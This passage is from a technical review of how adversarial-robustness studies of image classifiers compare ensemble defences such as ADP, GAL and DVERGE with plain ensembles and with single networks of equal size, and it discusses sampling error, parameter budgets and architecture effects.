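| CNN, SPSA | 40.6 | 45.1 | 47.5 | 6.9 | 4.5 (65%) |

Under PGD, about a third of the gain comes from the members for both ResNet-20 and the CNN. Under AutoAttack, the share is about half for ResNet-20 and 6% for the CNN. Because the share varies this much, a reader can't correct for a missing plain ensemble by subtracting a fixed fraction of the reported gain.

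The share also changes with the number of members. With two ResNet-20 members, the AutoAttack figures are 16.1% for the single network, 18.5% for ADV-EN and 18.8% for the new method, so 2.4 of the 2.7 points come from the second member. Under PGD, the new method leads ADV-EN by 3.0 points with two members and 4.8 with three, while ADP leads it by 1.4 and 1.3. Bui and colleagues conclude that their method makes better use of additional members. Two ensemble sizes are limited evidence of a trend, but testing only two-member ensembles would have underestimated the method.

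Some comparisons between unequal ensembles are also informative. Under PGD, an ensemble of two members trained with the new method scores 45.8%, while an ensemble of three ADP members scores 45.1%. The extra member favours ADP, so it cannot explain the new method's higher score.

Bui and colleagues also counted how many members of a two-member ensemble were right on each altered image. Both members failed on 49.5% of images with ADP and on the same share with the new method. Both were right on 25.7% with ADP and 39.9% with the new method. On the remaining images, 24.8% with ADP and 10.7% with the new method, only one member was right, and the ensemble's answer depended on which member was more confident. The ADP ensemble got more of these split cases wrong, 7.6% of all images against 5.0%, which accounts for the new method's higher overall accuracy of 45.5% against 42.9%.

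The ADP members were also much weaker individually. They scored 31.0% and 33.1% when attacked directly, compared with 41.7% and 41.4% for members trained with the new method. Bui and colleagues infer that an ensemble cannot withstand white-box attacks unless its members withstand direct attacks, even if attacks on one member rarely fool another.

### How much 1,000 images can show

The PGD results use all 10,000 test images, but the AutoAttack and SPSA results use only 1,000. A measured accuracy p on n randomly chosen images has a standard error of

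$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The standard error is 1.28 points for the new method's 20.8% under AutoAttack and 1.23 points for ADV-EN's 18.4%. If the two ensembles had faced separate samples, the standard error of the difference would be 1.77 points, and the 95% interval for the 2.4-point gain would run from about −1.1 to 5.9, which includes zero. By the same calculation, the 2.3-point gain from adding members is also uncertain. The total gain of 4.7 points is more than twice its standard error, and so is the method's 6.4-point gain on the CNN.

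Comparisons normally use the same images for every model, which makes the difference more precise. If the ensembles disagree on a share d of the images and differ in accuracy by Δ, the standard error of the difference is

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\Delta} = \sqrt{\frac{d-\Delta^2}{n}}$$

With Δ = 0.024 and n = 1,000, the gain is statistically distinguishable from zero if the ensembles differ in whether they are right on fewer than about 15% of the images. Researchers have this percentage once they have run the test, and publishing it would add only one column. If a paper gives only the two accuracies, readers have to use the wider interval. Neither formula allows for variation between training runs, and Bui and colleagues give one figure per method.

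With 10,000 test images, the standard error of the difference between two accuracies near 45% is about 0.7 points even for separate samples, so sampling of test images cannot explain the gains under PGD. The same three-member ResNet-20 ensemble scores 48.6% under PGD and 20.8% under AutoAttack, a gap far larger than the sampling error.

### Two kinds of plain ensemble

So far ADV-EN has served as the plain ensemble. The alternative is to attack and train each member separately, by setting λ_p and λ_d to zero. Bui and colleagues ran this version as an ablation, removing part of their method to see what it contributed. These are their results for three-member CNN ensembles, with perturbations limited to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.01 on CIFAR-100, a similar image dataset with 100 classes.

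| Robust accuracy (%) | Single network | ADV-EN | Members trained separately | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 38.0 | 40.8 | 44.5 | 46.8 |
| CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | 25.1 | 25.5 | 31.5 | 31.9 |
| CIFAR-100, PGD | 26.8 | 32.8 | 37.0 | 39.5 |
| CIFAR-100, AutoAttack | 15.3 | 15.8 | 26.1 | 25.9 |

When the control uses separately trained members, they account for 6.4 of the 6.8 points gained on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack (94%), instead of 0.4. On CIFAR-100 they account for all of the gain, and the full method scores 0.2 points lower than the control. The method still adds 2.3 and 2.5 points under PGD, and 4.5 points on CIFAR-10 under a version of PGD that targets each wrong class in turn.

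The ablation averages three separately trained networks, which is the simplest ensemble that can be built from the single-network baseline. But Bui and colleagues present it as a variant of their own method that already beats ADP, and attribute its success to the diversity of the examples its members learn from. On this evidence, most of the advantage over ADV-EN under AutoAttack comes from attacking the members separately, and the promoting and demoting terms add little. The ablation covers only the CNN, so we don't know how much each component contributes to the ResNet-20 gains.

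Separate training is not always the stronger control. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *DVERGE*, trained their plain adversarial ensembles on examples made against the whole ensemble and report that this gave the best robustness in their setting. The two groups used different training recipes, and neither result rules out the other. A careful study should run both kinds of plain ensemble and compare the new method with the better one.

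*Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense* (Deng and Mu, 2023) gives a theoretical reason why plain members can help. Deng and Mu consider pairs of nearby training examples from different classes. These pairs are hard for robust networks because adversarial training flattens the loss, which makes a network's output change more slowly between nearby inputs. They prove that the average of two networks has a lower expected error on these pairs than one network of the same kind.

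The proof applies to fully connected networks and relies on several assumptions. The main one is that, with a probability of at least 42.5%, a network classifies one example of the pair correctly with a high score and mistakes the other for the same class with a lower score. Correct answers therefore tend to outweigh errors when the scores are averaged, as in the example of the cat. The theorem doesn't estimate the size of the improvement. It also compares two networks with a single network the size of each one, so it doesn't show whether a single network twice as large would do as well.

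### ADP, GAL and DVERGE

Much of the research on ensemble defences tries to make the members fail on different inputs. ADP does this through the probabilities that members give to the wrong classes. Take each member's wrong-class probabilities on an image, scale them to a vector of length one, and make the vectors the columns of a matrix M. ADP adds the following reward to the training objective:

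$$\alpha\, H(\mathcal{F}) + \beta \log\det(M^{\top}M)$$

The determinant is the squared volume spanned by the vectors. It is 1 when they are at right angles and 0 when two of them coincide. Two members can both give "dog" a probability of 0.7 while one divides the rest among "car", "frog" and "ship" and the other among "plane", "truck" and "cat". An attacker then has no wrong class that both already favour. The other term rewards entropy in the ensemble's average prediction ℱ, which makes the ensemble less confident. Without it, the best solution gives the true class a probability of 1 and leaves nothing to divide among the wrong classes.

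*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, the paper that introduced ADP, includes a plain ensemble of three ResNet-20 members without adversarial training. Under ten steps of PGD with a limit of 0.01, the plain ensemble scored 23.4%, the entropy term alone raised this to 43.2%, and the full method reached 48.4%. The diversity term, which gives the method its name, added 5.2 of the 25.0 points gained. However, according to the paper, entropy alone already made the members much more diverse than plain ones.

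With five members, the plain ensemble scored 37.4% and ADP 44.2%. ADP's advantage fell from 25.0 points to 6.8, mostly because the plain ensemble gained 14 points from the two extra members. ADP also helps less when the plain ensemble is adversarially trained against PGD, raising accuracy from 32.8% to 36.2% at a limit of 0.02.

*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training* (Kariyappa and Qureshi, 2019) adds a penalty called gradient alignment loss (GAL) to the members' average classification loss. The penalty grows as the members' input gradients, which show how to change each pixel to increase a member's loss, point in more similar directions. It is meant to shrink the set of perturbations that fool several members at once. A larger weight on the penalty improves robustness but lowers accuracy on unaltered images.

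The method has a geometric limit because two gradients can point in opposite directions, with a cosine of −1, but three cannot all oppose one another. For M vectors, the average cosine over all pairs is at least −1/(M−1), which is −0.5 for three members and −0.14 for eight. Bui and colleagues describe GAL as difficult to extend beyond two members.

DVERGE has members learn from one another's weaknesses. It takes two training images, say a ship and a cat, and alters the ship slightly until one of the hidden layers in member j responds as it would to the cat. The picture still looks like a ship, but member j tends to call it a cat. The other members then learn to classify it as a ship. Formally, member i minimises

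$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{j\neq i} L_i\big(x'_j(x, x_s),\, y_s\big)$$

where x_s is the ship with label y_s, x is the cat, and x′_j is the ship as altered for member j. Unlike in adversarial training, no member has to withstand attacks on itself, so each may keep its own weaknesses as long as the others do not share them.

Yang and colleagues compared DVERGE, ADP and GAL in ensembles of ResNet-20 members with averaged outputs. They gave fairness as their reason for using one architecture. They measured how often an example that fooled one member also fooled another. In three-member ensembles with a perturbation limit of 0.03, about 8/255, this happened 3–6% of the time with DVERGE and 60–70% with ADP. With GAL, more than 80% of examples transferred between two of the three members.

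### Unequal numbers of members

Yang and colleagues tested each method with three, five and eight members on 1,000 images. *Ensemble-in-One* (Cai, Ning and colleagues, 2023) reprints the results in a table. The plain ensembles were trained normally on unaltered images. For the black-box test, Yang and colleagues used separately trained plain ensembles to make 30 altered versions of each image, and counted the image as correct only if the defended ensemble classified all 30 correctly. The white-box test allows much smaller alterations, so the upper and lower halves of the table are not comparable.

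| Accuracy under attack (%) | 3 members | 5 members | 8 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box, limit 0.03: plain | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ADP | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GAL | 39.7 | 32.4 | 22.4 |
| DVERGE | 53.2 | 57.2 | 63.6 |
| White-box, limit 0.01: plain | 1.5 | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| ADP | 9.6 | 11.8 | 12.0 |
| GAL | 11.4 | 31.7 | 37.0 |
| DVERGE | 40.0 | 48.9 | 57.9 |

In the white-box test, DVERGE leads GAL by 28.6, 17.2 and 20.9 points when both have the same number of members. But eight GAL members score 37.0%, only 3.0 points below three DVERGE members, a gap within sampling error for 1,000 images. Eight DVERGE members lead three GAL members by 46.5 points. The choice of ensemble sizes could therefore make the methods look nearly equal or make one look five times as accurate as the other. Unequal sizes can also reverse a ranking. GAL beats ADP at every matched size in this test, but eight ADP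 members score slightly more than three GAL members, 12.0% against 11.4%.

Adding members does not always help. GAL's black-box accuracy falls from 39.7% with three members to 22.4% with eight, even though its white-box accuracy more than triples. The limit on opposing gradients may contribute, but Yang and colleagues do not test this explanation. DVERGE leads GAL by 13.5 points in the black-box test with three members and by 41.2 with eight, so the result of a matched comparison depends on the number chosen. Anyone choosing GAL to resist black-box attacks would use three members, which also need less computation. It is therefore worth reporting each method at its best size within the largest budget allowed, alongside the matched comparison.

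Settings can also favour one method at some ensemble sizes. Yang and colleagues chose a separate limit on DVERGE's image changes for each ensemble size, using 0.07 for three members and 0.05 for five and eight, but used the recommended settings for ADP and GAL.

The plain ensembles in the table gain only 1.7 points in the white-box test between three and eight members, so extra members alone cannot explain DVERGE's gain of 17.9. Ordinary training is a weak control, however. Yang and colleagues also trained plain ensembles adversarially. In the same test, averaged over three runs, these scored 69.1% with three members and 70.9% with eight, while DVERGE with eight scored 56.5%. At the 0.03 limit, the gap with eight members each widened to 48.9% against 10.7%. DVERGE does better on unaltered images, classifying about 91% correctly, compared with 77–79% for the adversarially trained ensembles.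 Yang and colleagues say that DVERGE with the fewest members beats every size of plain training, ADP and GAL. This does not hold in their averaged white-box results at the 0.01 limit, where eight GAL members scored 38.8% and three DVERGE members 37.4%, the reverse of their order in the table.

### Recent practice

Three members remain a common choice, according to *Learning from Peers*. The paper's method gives extra weight to images on which the other members disagree. With three ResNet-20 members on CIFAR-10, it scored 59.25% under 20-step PGD. The best of six published rivals, which include ADP, GAL and DVERGE, scored 51.44%, 7.81 points lower. In the paper's ablation, an ensemble with the same training recipe but none of the new terms scored 56.36%, which also beat all six rivals. The recipe therefore accounts for 4.92 of the 7.81 points and the new terms for 2.89. The full method also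 led the best rival by 4.04 points under AutoAttack, but the ablation does not include that attack, so the split for that lead is unknown.

Adding a fourth member increased the number of parameters by a third. Accuracy rose by a little over one point under AutoAttack but did not rise under PGD. The paper reports that computation and training time increased significantly.

The accuracy of plain ensembles also varies greatly between papers. Ensembles of three adversarially trained ResNet-20s scored 43.8% under PGD in Bui and colleagues' tests, 48.2% in Yang and colleagues' and 56.36% in *Learning from Peers*. The attacks differed in their number of steps, but Yang and colleagues found that running theirs for up to 20 times as many steps lowered accuracy by no more than 1.2 points. Most of the spread probably comes from the training recipes. Because the spread is larger than any gain that these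 papers attribute to their new terms, researchers have to train their own plain ensemble as a control, with the same recipe as the new method, rather than take one from another paper.

*AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a system for self-driving cars, uses many more members. It defends object detectors, which find and label things like stop signs in camera images, against printed patches that make an object go undetected. For every frame, a generator network turns random noise into small changes to a base detector's weights, producing a new set of detectors. Each detector also sees the image with its pixels shuffled differently. The paper reports the attack success rate, the share of frames in which the patch works, so lower is better.

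As the ensemble grew from 2 to 30 detectors, the attack success rate fell, with smaller gains beyond 10, and accuracy on ordinary images declined slightly. An ensemble of K detectors needed about (1.148K + 1.63) times as much computation as the base detector alone, so ten detectors needed 13 times as much and thirty would need 36 times as much. On a computer of the kind used in vehicles, the ten-detector version processed 5.4 frames per second, compared with 66.9 for the base detector. With a different detector design, ensembles of two, three and four gave attack success rates of 9.0%, 9.8% and 9.0%, which shows no benefit from the additional members.

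AdROD's ablation also includes a plain ensemble, with neither the penalty for similar weights nor the pixel shuffling. Against one type of patch on stop signs, the attack succeeded 72.8% of the time on the undefended detector and 70.5% on the plain ensemble. Adding both components lowered the rate to 19.5%. Using an ensemble therefore accounts for 2.3 points of the 53.3-point reduction. An object counted as found if any detector found it, so ten detectors that each missed 72.8% of signs independently would all miss only about 4% of them. The plain ensemble's 70.5% means that its members nearly always missed the same signs, probably because one generator had produced them all from the same base detector. Ten separately trained detectors might have shared fewer failures and made a stronger control.

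## One large network against a committee of the same total size

Comparing committees of matched size doesn't show whether a single network of the same total size would do better. To test this, a study has to include a single network with as many parameters as all the committee's members combined. Making that network as wide as all the members put together would give it far too many parameters.

### Equal width and equal parameters

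Suppose each of M members has a layer with c channels in and c channels out. With 3×3 filters, the layer has 9c² weights. Placed side by side, the members' layers form one layer with Mc channels, and its weights fall into blocks:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} W_1 & 0 & \cdots & 0\\ 0 & W_2 & \cdots & 0\\ \vdots & \vdots & \ddots & \vdots\\ 0 & 0 & \cdots & W_M \end{pmatrix}$$

W_m holds the filters of member m, and the zeros mean that no member takes input from another's channels. The committee therefore has 9Mc² weights in this layer. An ordinary layer of the same width, which connects every incoming channel to every outgoing one, has 9M²c², or M times as many. A few layers, such as the one that takes the three colour channels as input, don't follow this rule, but they hold a tiny share of the total weights.

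A single network with the same number of parameters as a committee of M networks is only √M times as wide as one member. It is 1.41 times as wide for a pair, twice as wide for four members and four times as wide for sixteen. The single network and the committee do about the same amount of arithmetic per prediction, but the committee produces √M times as many activations.

A single network as wide as the whole committee can reproduce it exactly if the connections between blocks are set to zero, provided that the committee averages raw class scores and not probabilities. If the wide network still performs worse, it had the capacity to do as well, but training failed to find the solution. A network with the same number of parameters as the committee can't reproduce it in this way, so this comparison shows whether those parameters are better used for connections or for extra channels.

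### A pair of large networks against a wider one

*Strength in Numbers* tested this with adversarially trained WideResNets on CIFAR-10. The basic model, SingleAdv, was a WRN-28-10. DoubleAdv, the control for size, was the same network at width 15. Ensemble2Adv was two WRN-28-10s trained jointly, with each attack aimed at their average. Separate2Adv averaged two SingleAdv networks trained independently. The researchers trained each model with three random seeds, giving equal weight to unaltered images and images altered by seven attack steps.

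The final test ran two attacks for 500 steps at the 8/255 limit. One used the sign-based steps of ordinary PGD. The other, which the paper calls PGD, used steps chosen by Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each pixel value.

| | Parameters (millions, approximate) | Unaltered images (%) | 500 Adam steps (%) | 500 sign steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SingleAdv | 36 | 84 | 44 | 46 |
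| DoubleAdv | 81 | 85 | 47 | 47 |
| Separate2Adv | 72 | – | 47 | 49 |
| Ensemble2Adv | 72 | 87 | 52 | 55 |

Width 15 gives 1.5² = 2.25 times the parameters of width 10, so the control was about an eighth larger than the pair. The jointly trained pair still scored five points higher under one attack and eight points higher under the other.

Separate2Adv has the same structure and size as Ensemble2Adv, but its members were trained separately. Under the Adam attack it only equalled the wide network, so Ensemble2Adv's lead came from joint training. Roughly doubling the parameters added three points, whether the researchers widened the network or added a second, separately trained member. Joint training added another five.

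The members of a jointly trained committee are also hardly independent models. When the researchers attacked the members of a four-network committee one at a time, the best scored 43.9% and the worst 23.7%, while the whole committee scored 49.7% under the strongest attack they found. On unaltered images, one member scored only 49.0%, compared with 87.6% for the committee. Joint training in effect produced one network in four unconnected parts, so the experiment compares two architectures as much as it compares a committee with a single model. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that members are more confident on images where they are robust, which would give their correct answers more weight in the average.

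*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) combined several vision encoders, the networks that turn a picture into numbers a language model can use. In every configuration, the least robust encoder limited the robustness of the whole system. An attacker who can make the answer wrong by fooling one encoder doesn't need to fool the others. In a committee that averages its members' probabilities, by contrast, a confident, correct member can outweigh a mistaken one.

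*Strength in Numbers* reports whole percentages and no spread between runs, which weakens its result. Even so, a gap of five points on 10,000 images is too large to be sampling error. Tuning is a more serious weakness. DoubleAdv used the same settings as the narrower network, but Wu, Chen and colleagues found that wide networks often need a larger λ, the weight on the adversarial part of the loss. *Strength in Numbers* weights ordinary and adversarial loss equally, which corresponds to λ = 0.5, half the standard setting. Better tuning of DoubleAdv might have closed part of the gap, but the pair might also have gained from tuning.

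Adding more members did not extend the lead. Under 20 steps of the Adam attack, the jointly trained committees of two and four both scored 52% at their selected checkpoints, and 52% and 53% respectively when averaged over the last ten evaluations. The larger committee did better only under weaker attacks, scoring 58% to the smaller one's 56% after five steps. The paper did not include a single network of width 20, which would have matched the four-member committee in size. It also left open how many networks a fixed number of parameters should be divided among. For example, four networks of width 7 have about as many parameters in total as two of width 10.

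### Small networks with added noise

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2019), in *ResNets Ensemble via the Feynman-Kac Formalism to Improve Natural and Robust Accuracies*, report another case in which a pair of networks outperforms a slightly larger single network. Their method, EnResNet, adds random noise to the output of every residual block, the repeated unit of a ResNet, and averages several such networks. They model how data passes through the network as a transport equation from physics. The noise adds diffusion to the equation, which smooths its solution, so a small change in the input should cause only a small change in the output.

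Two noisy ResNet-20s, with about 0.54 million parameters between them, scored 50.06% on CIFAR-10 under 20 steps of sign-based PGD. A WRN-14-2 with 0.69 million scored 48.85%. Wang and colleagues conclude that their committee is more robust than a WideResNet of the same size. But the WideResNet had no added noise, so the two systems differed in more than the number of networks. Other results in the paper make it possible to separate the two effects.

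| CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | Parameters (millions) | Unaltered images | 20-step PGD | C&W attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 0.27 | 75.11 | 46.03 | 58.73 |
| Two ResNet-20s, trained jointly | 0.54 | 75.75 | 47.28 | 59.73 |
| Two ResNet-20s, trained separately | 0.54 | 74.96 | 47.86 | 59.80 |
| ResNet-44 | 0.66 | 78.89 | 48.85 | 61.33 |
| WRN-14-2 | 0.69 | 78.37 | 48.85 | 60.30 |
| Noisy ResNet-20 | 0.27 | 77.21 | 49.06 | 65.69 |
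| Two noisy ResNet-20s | 0.54 | 80.34 | 50.06 | 66.47 |
| Noisy ResNet-44 | 0.66 | 82.03 | 51.83 | 66.00 |
| Five noisy ResNet-20s | 1.35 | 82.52 | 51.48 | 67.73 |

C&W is an attack by Carlini and Wagner that uses optimisation to search for a small alteration. A single noisy ResNet-20 beats the WRN-14-2 under both attacks with less than half its parameters, so noise is enough to explain the pair's win. Without noise, the pair loses to the WRN-14-2 by 1.0 to 1.6 points under PGD. From ResNet-20 to ResNet-44, accuracy rises by about 2.2 points per doubling of parameters, and at that rate the pair's smaller size accounts for 0.8 points of the deficit.

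When both sides have noise, the single ResNet-44 beats the pair of ResNet-20s by 1.77 points under PGD, with 22% more parameters. It also slightly outperforms five noisy ResNet-20s, which together have twice its parameters. Under the C&W attack, however, the pair beats the ResNet-44 by 0.47 points and the group of five beats it by 1.73. The deeper network's advantage therefore depends on the attack, but none of these results show that splitting a budget of half a million parameters across several networks improves robustness to PGD.

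Joint training did not help either. Without noise, the separately trained pair was 0.58 points better under PGD than the jointly trained pair, whereas *Strength in Numbers* found joint training five points better. The networks in that study were more than a hundred times as large and trained for far longer, and either difference could have affected the result.

### Splitting a fixed budget without an attacker

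Studies of ordinary accuracy have covered many more ways of dividing a budget. Let Q(M, s) be the accuracy of a committee of M networks with s parameters each. With a total budget of B parameters, the committee beats the single network if

$$Q(M, B/M) - Q(1, B/M) \;>\; Q(1, B) - Q(1, B/M)$$

A committee of M small networks outperforms one large network of the same total size when the gain from averaging exceeds the accuracy lost by making each network M times smaller. Large networks gain little from further growth, so this loss should shrink as the total size increases, and the committee should start to do better.

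Chirkova, Lobacheva and Vetrov (2020), in *Deep Ensembles on a Fixed Memory Budget*, found this pattern in two types of image network and in a translation model. They divided a fixed parameter budget among 1, 2, 4, 8 or more networks and adjusted the width of each to fit. With the 36.8 million parameters of a WRN-28-10, the best choice on CIFAR-100 was sixteen networks, each a quarter as wide, which reached 82.52% accuracy compared with 80.60% for the single network. Splitting helped at all but a few of the smallest budgets, and larger budgets favoured both more networks and larger ones.

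When Chirkova and colleagues tuned the settings for each size of image network, the best committees had fewer and larger members than when they used the same settings for every size. Tuning mostly meant choosing the right amount of regularisation, which keeps a network from fitting its training data too closely. Large networks benefited most from tuning, so a comparison without it can unfairly favour the committee.

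In a companion study, Lobacheva, Chirkova and colleagues (2020), in *On Power Laws in Deep Ensembles*, examined a loss that also penalises misplaced confidence. Suppose that, on a given image, the members' probabilities for the true class are independent draws with mean μ and variance σ². The expected loss of n members is then approximately

$$\mathrm{NLL}_n \approx -\log \mu + \frac{\sigma^2}{2\mu^2 n}$$

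Adding members reduces only the second term. For example, with μ = 0.5 and σ = 0.2, that term falls from 0.08 for one network to 0.02 for four, while the first stays at 0.69. Only better members can reduce the first term. In their experiments, which also corrected each model for overconfidence, a committee again beat one network of the same total size over a wide range of budgets. The largest WideResNets gained less from averaging than smaller ones, possibly because they needed more regularisation or because wide networks make more similar predictions.

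Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2025), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, argue instead that committees and larger single models perform about equally well. Their theory concerns random-feature models, which resemble neural networks with only the last layer trained. Each model computes a fixed set of random features of the input, more than there are training examples, and learns one weight per feature. Under mild conditions on the features and with no regularisation, an infinite committee of these models makes exactly the same predictions as a single model with infinitely many features.

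For finite budgets, the comparison is between M models of D features each and one model of MD features. Both have the same expected prediction. Averaging M independent models divides the variance by M, and giving one model M times as many features divides it by roughly M too, so the errors should be similar. With slight regularisation, the gap between the infinite committee and the infinite single model grows at most in proportion to the regularisation strength. In an experiment on house prices, committees of small neural networks did about as well as single networks with the same number of parameters.

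Much of the disagreement may come from differences in how the number of parameters grows with width. A random-feature model has one learned parameter per feature, so matching total width also matches parameters, but in a convolutional network the number of parameters grows with the square of the width. At equal parameters, Chirkova and colleagues' sixteen networks had four times the total width of the single one. Dern and colleagues also cite experiments by Abe and colleagues in which the predictions of four ResNet-18s closely tracked those of one network four times as wide, which has about four times as many parameters as the whole committee. If performance depends on total width, a committee of deep networks can equal a single network with many more parameters, and the theory is consistent with a committee outperforming a single network at equal parameters.

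### How an attacker changes the calculation

None of these results carries over directly to adversarial robustness, because both sides of the inequality change under attack. Gowal and colleagues showed in their tests that making a network smaller reduces accuracy much more under attack than on clean inputs.

Averaging may also help less under a white-box attack. The formula from Lobacheva and colleagues treats the members' probabilities on an image as independent draws, which is reasonable when nobody has chosen the image with the members in mind. A white-box attacker sees all the members and then looks for an alteration that lowers their average probability for the true class. This raises the first term of the loss, which adding equally good members cannot reduce.

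The equivalence in Dern and colleagues extends to attacks in the infinite limit, because two models that give the same answer to every possible input are equally vulnerable. Their result for finite budgets is weaker, since it bounds the typical difference between the models, and an attacker searches for atypical inputs. Their models also learn only from unaltered data. They conclude that committees offer no additional robustness, but they mean robustness to a change in the kind of data a model receives.

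Under attack, a network with three times the parameters of a ResNet-20 should score roughly 3.5 points more than a ResNet-20, based on the gain of 2.2 points per doubling of parameters between ResNet-20 and ResNet-44. In Bui and colleagues' PGD tests, three jointly trained ResNet-20s gained only 2.4 points over one, so a single larger network would probably have beaten them. Bui and colleagues' new training method gained 7.2 points with three ResNet-20s, which would probably have beaten the larger network, at least if that network had ordinary adversarial training. The estimate combines results from two training recipes and takes its rate from deeper networks, not wider ones. Training and testing one network of the larger size would give a direct measurement.

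The gain a committee needs to beat a single network of the same total size also falls as networks grow. In the networks compared earlier, each doubling above 36 million parameters adds only about one point. That fits the success of the pair in *Strength in Numbers* and the weak results of the noise-free ResNet-20s, although two studies with different recipes can't establish a trend.

### Theorems about committees under attack

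*The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) studies sets of models that perform almost equally well on the same data. It proves that if an attack fools the members of a committee independently, the chance that it defeats a majority vote falls exponentially as the committee grows. But each new member adds parameters. If the total number of parameters is fixed, adding members means making each one smaller, and smaller networks are easier to fool.

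The effect is severe at the robust accuracies common on CIFAR-10. If each of three members fails independently with probability p, most of them fail with probability 3p² − 2p³. To match one large network that fails on 45% of images, each small member can fail on at most 46.7%. Each member's robust accuracy can therefore be only 1.7 points below the large network's, about half the drop that the estimate above suggests for a threefold reduction in size. If the large network fails on 30% of images, each member can fail on up to 36.3%, so a vote allows more shrinking when the networks are more robust. Real members share many failures, which makes the committee less robust, but averaging probabilities can do better than a vote by giving confident members more weight.

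Deng and Mu's theorem on hard pairs of nearby images doesn't match capacity either, since the committee has twice as many parameters as the single network. It also assumes limits on the curvature of the networks' loss and on a quantity computed from their weights.

The proof gives formulas for both errors in terms of p, the probability (at least 42.5% by assumption) that a network gets one image of a pair right while mistaking the other for the same class:

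$$r_1 = 1 - p + \tfrac{1}{2}p^2, \qquad r_2 = 1 - 3p^2 + 3p^3 - \tfrac{3}{4}p^4$$

Here r₁ is the error of one network and r₂ that of two. At p = 0.45, adding the second network lowers the error from 65.1% to 63.5%. By the same formulas, a single network would reach 63.5% if its p rose from 0.45 to 0.48. The theorem doesn't specify how p depends on network size, so a single network might well achieve that increase if it were enlarged by as many parameters as the second network has. The main experiments don't test this, because they compare committees of eight ResNet-20s only with one another.

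### Committees made from one pruned network

Recent work has also tried to get the benefits of a committee without multiplying the parameters. In *Two is Better than One*, Jung and Song (2025) make several pruned copies of one adversarially trained network, using a different measure of importance for each copy to remove the weights that seem to matter least. Each copy keeps a different part of the original, and the copies form a committee. To choose the members, they estimate how often one randomly chosen member fails under attack and how often two fail together, and favour combinations in which joint failures are rare. When making a prediction, the method adds members only until the answer passes a robustness test.

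Jung and Song report better robustness on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of house numbers than earlier methods for pruning robust networks, with predictions up to 1.86 times as fast. They also observe that a committee becomes less robust as its members shrink, so they put much effort into making the members differ. A comparison at equal size has to count the weights that remain in every member. Four members that each keep 5% of the original weights should be compared with one network that keeps 20%, since a single member has only a quarter of the committee's parameters.

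## Architecture, training data and training effort as sources of unfairness

Two networks with the same number of parameters can differ in how those parameters are arranged, which images they were trained on, how long they were trained and how much effort went into tuning their hyperparameters. Each of these differences can change robust accuracy by more than the one or two percentage points that a new defence typically adds.

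### Depth, width and the placement of layers

Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, adversarially trained WideResNets of several shapes on CIFAR-10. Two of these, WRN-46-15 and WRN-28-20, have close to 147 million parameters each, need about the same computation per prediction and took about five hours to train. The deeper, narrower WRN-46-15 scored 0.96 points higher, or 0.66 points higher when both networks were trained with extra images. Repeated runs of a smaller network varied by about 0.25 points, so chance might explain the smaller gap but probably not the larger one.

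Moving layers between parts of a network can matter much more. A WideResNet has three stages, each built from blocks of two layers. A layer in the last stage has about sixteen times as many weights as one in the first but requires the same amount of arithmetic. In a WRN-34-10, which has five blocks per stage, the last stage holds about three quarters of the weights.

In *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021) trained 125 versions of this network, with one, three, five, seven or nine blocks in each stage. Among versions with about 20 million parameters, accuracy under 20-step PGD differed by about six points. The best version overall had nine, seven and one blocks in its three stages, and half the parameters of the standard network. It scored about 54%, compared with about 52% for the standard network, which ranked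 45th. Removing blocks from the first two stages lowered robust accuracy and removing them from the last stage raised it, though removing the last stage completely lowered it by two points.

Their explanation uses the Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast a network's output can change with its input. For a network of n fully connected layers with random Gaussian weights, where layer j has h_j units and weights of standard deviation σ_j, they prove that the expected constant is at most

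$$\prod_{j=1}^{n}\left(\sqrt{h_{j-1}}+\sqrt{h_j}\right)\sigma_j$$

The bound grows with width and exponentially with depth, so a larger network can be less stable. But it applies to random weights and gives no reason to treat the last stage differently from the others. That reason comes from measurements of trained networks, in which narrowing the last stage made the output less sensitive to attack, while narrowing the first stage did not.

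Huang, Wang and colleagues then built WRN-34-R, which has wide early stages and a narrow last one, and compared it with a WRN-34-12 of nearly the same parameter count. In *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2023), Huang, Lu and colleagues retrained both, along with other WideResNets and a new family, RobustResNet, which uses a different block and is deeper and narrower. They trained all the networks in the table with the same version of TRADES, and the AutoAttack scores are averages over three runs. Their operation counts are half those given earlier for the same networks, apparently because they count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation.

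| CIFAR-10 | Parameters (millions) | Operations per image (billions) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RobustResNet-A1 | 19 | 5.1 | 54.42 |
| WRN-28-10 | 37 | 5.2 | 51.66 |
| WRN-34-12 | 67 | 9.6 | 51.97 |
| WRN-34-R | 68 | 19.1 | 53.23 |
| WRN-46-14 | 128 | 18.6 | 52.63 |
| WRN-70-16 | 267 | 38.8 | 52.80 |
| RobustResNet-A4 | 147 | 39.4 | 56.29 |

WRN-34-R scores 1.26 points higher than WRN-34-12 with the same number of parameters, but it uses twice as much computation. It scores only 0.60 points higher than WRN-46-14, which uses about as much computation as it does. The RobustResNets show a larger effect. RobustResNet-A1 scores 2.76 points higher than WRN-28-10 with half the parameters and the same amount of computation, whereas going from WRN-28-10 to WRN-70-16 adds 1.14 points for seven times the parameters. If somebody tested a new defence on RobustResNet-A1 and the old one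 on WRN-28-10, a reader comparing parameter counts would think the new defence was at a disadvantage, although its architecture would give it an advantage of almost three points.

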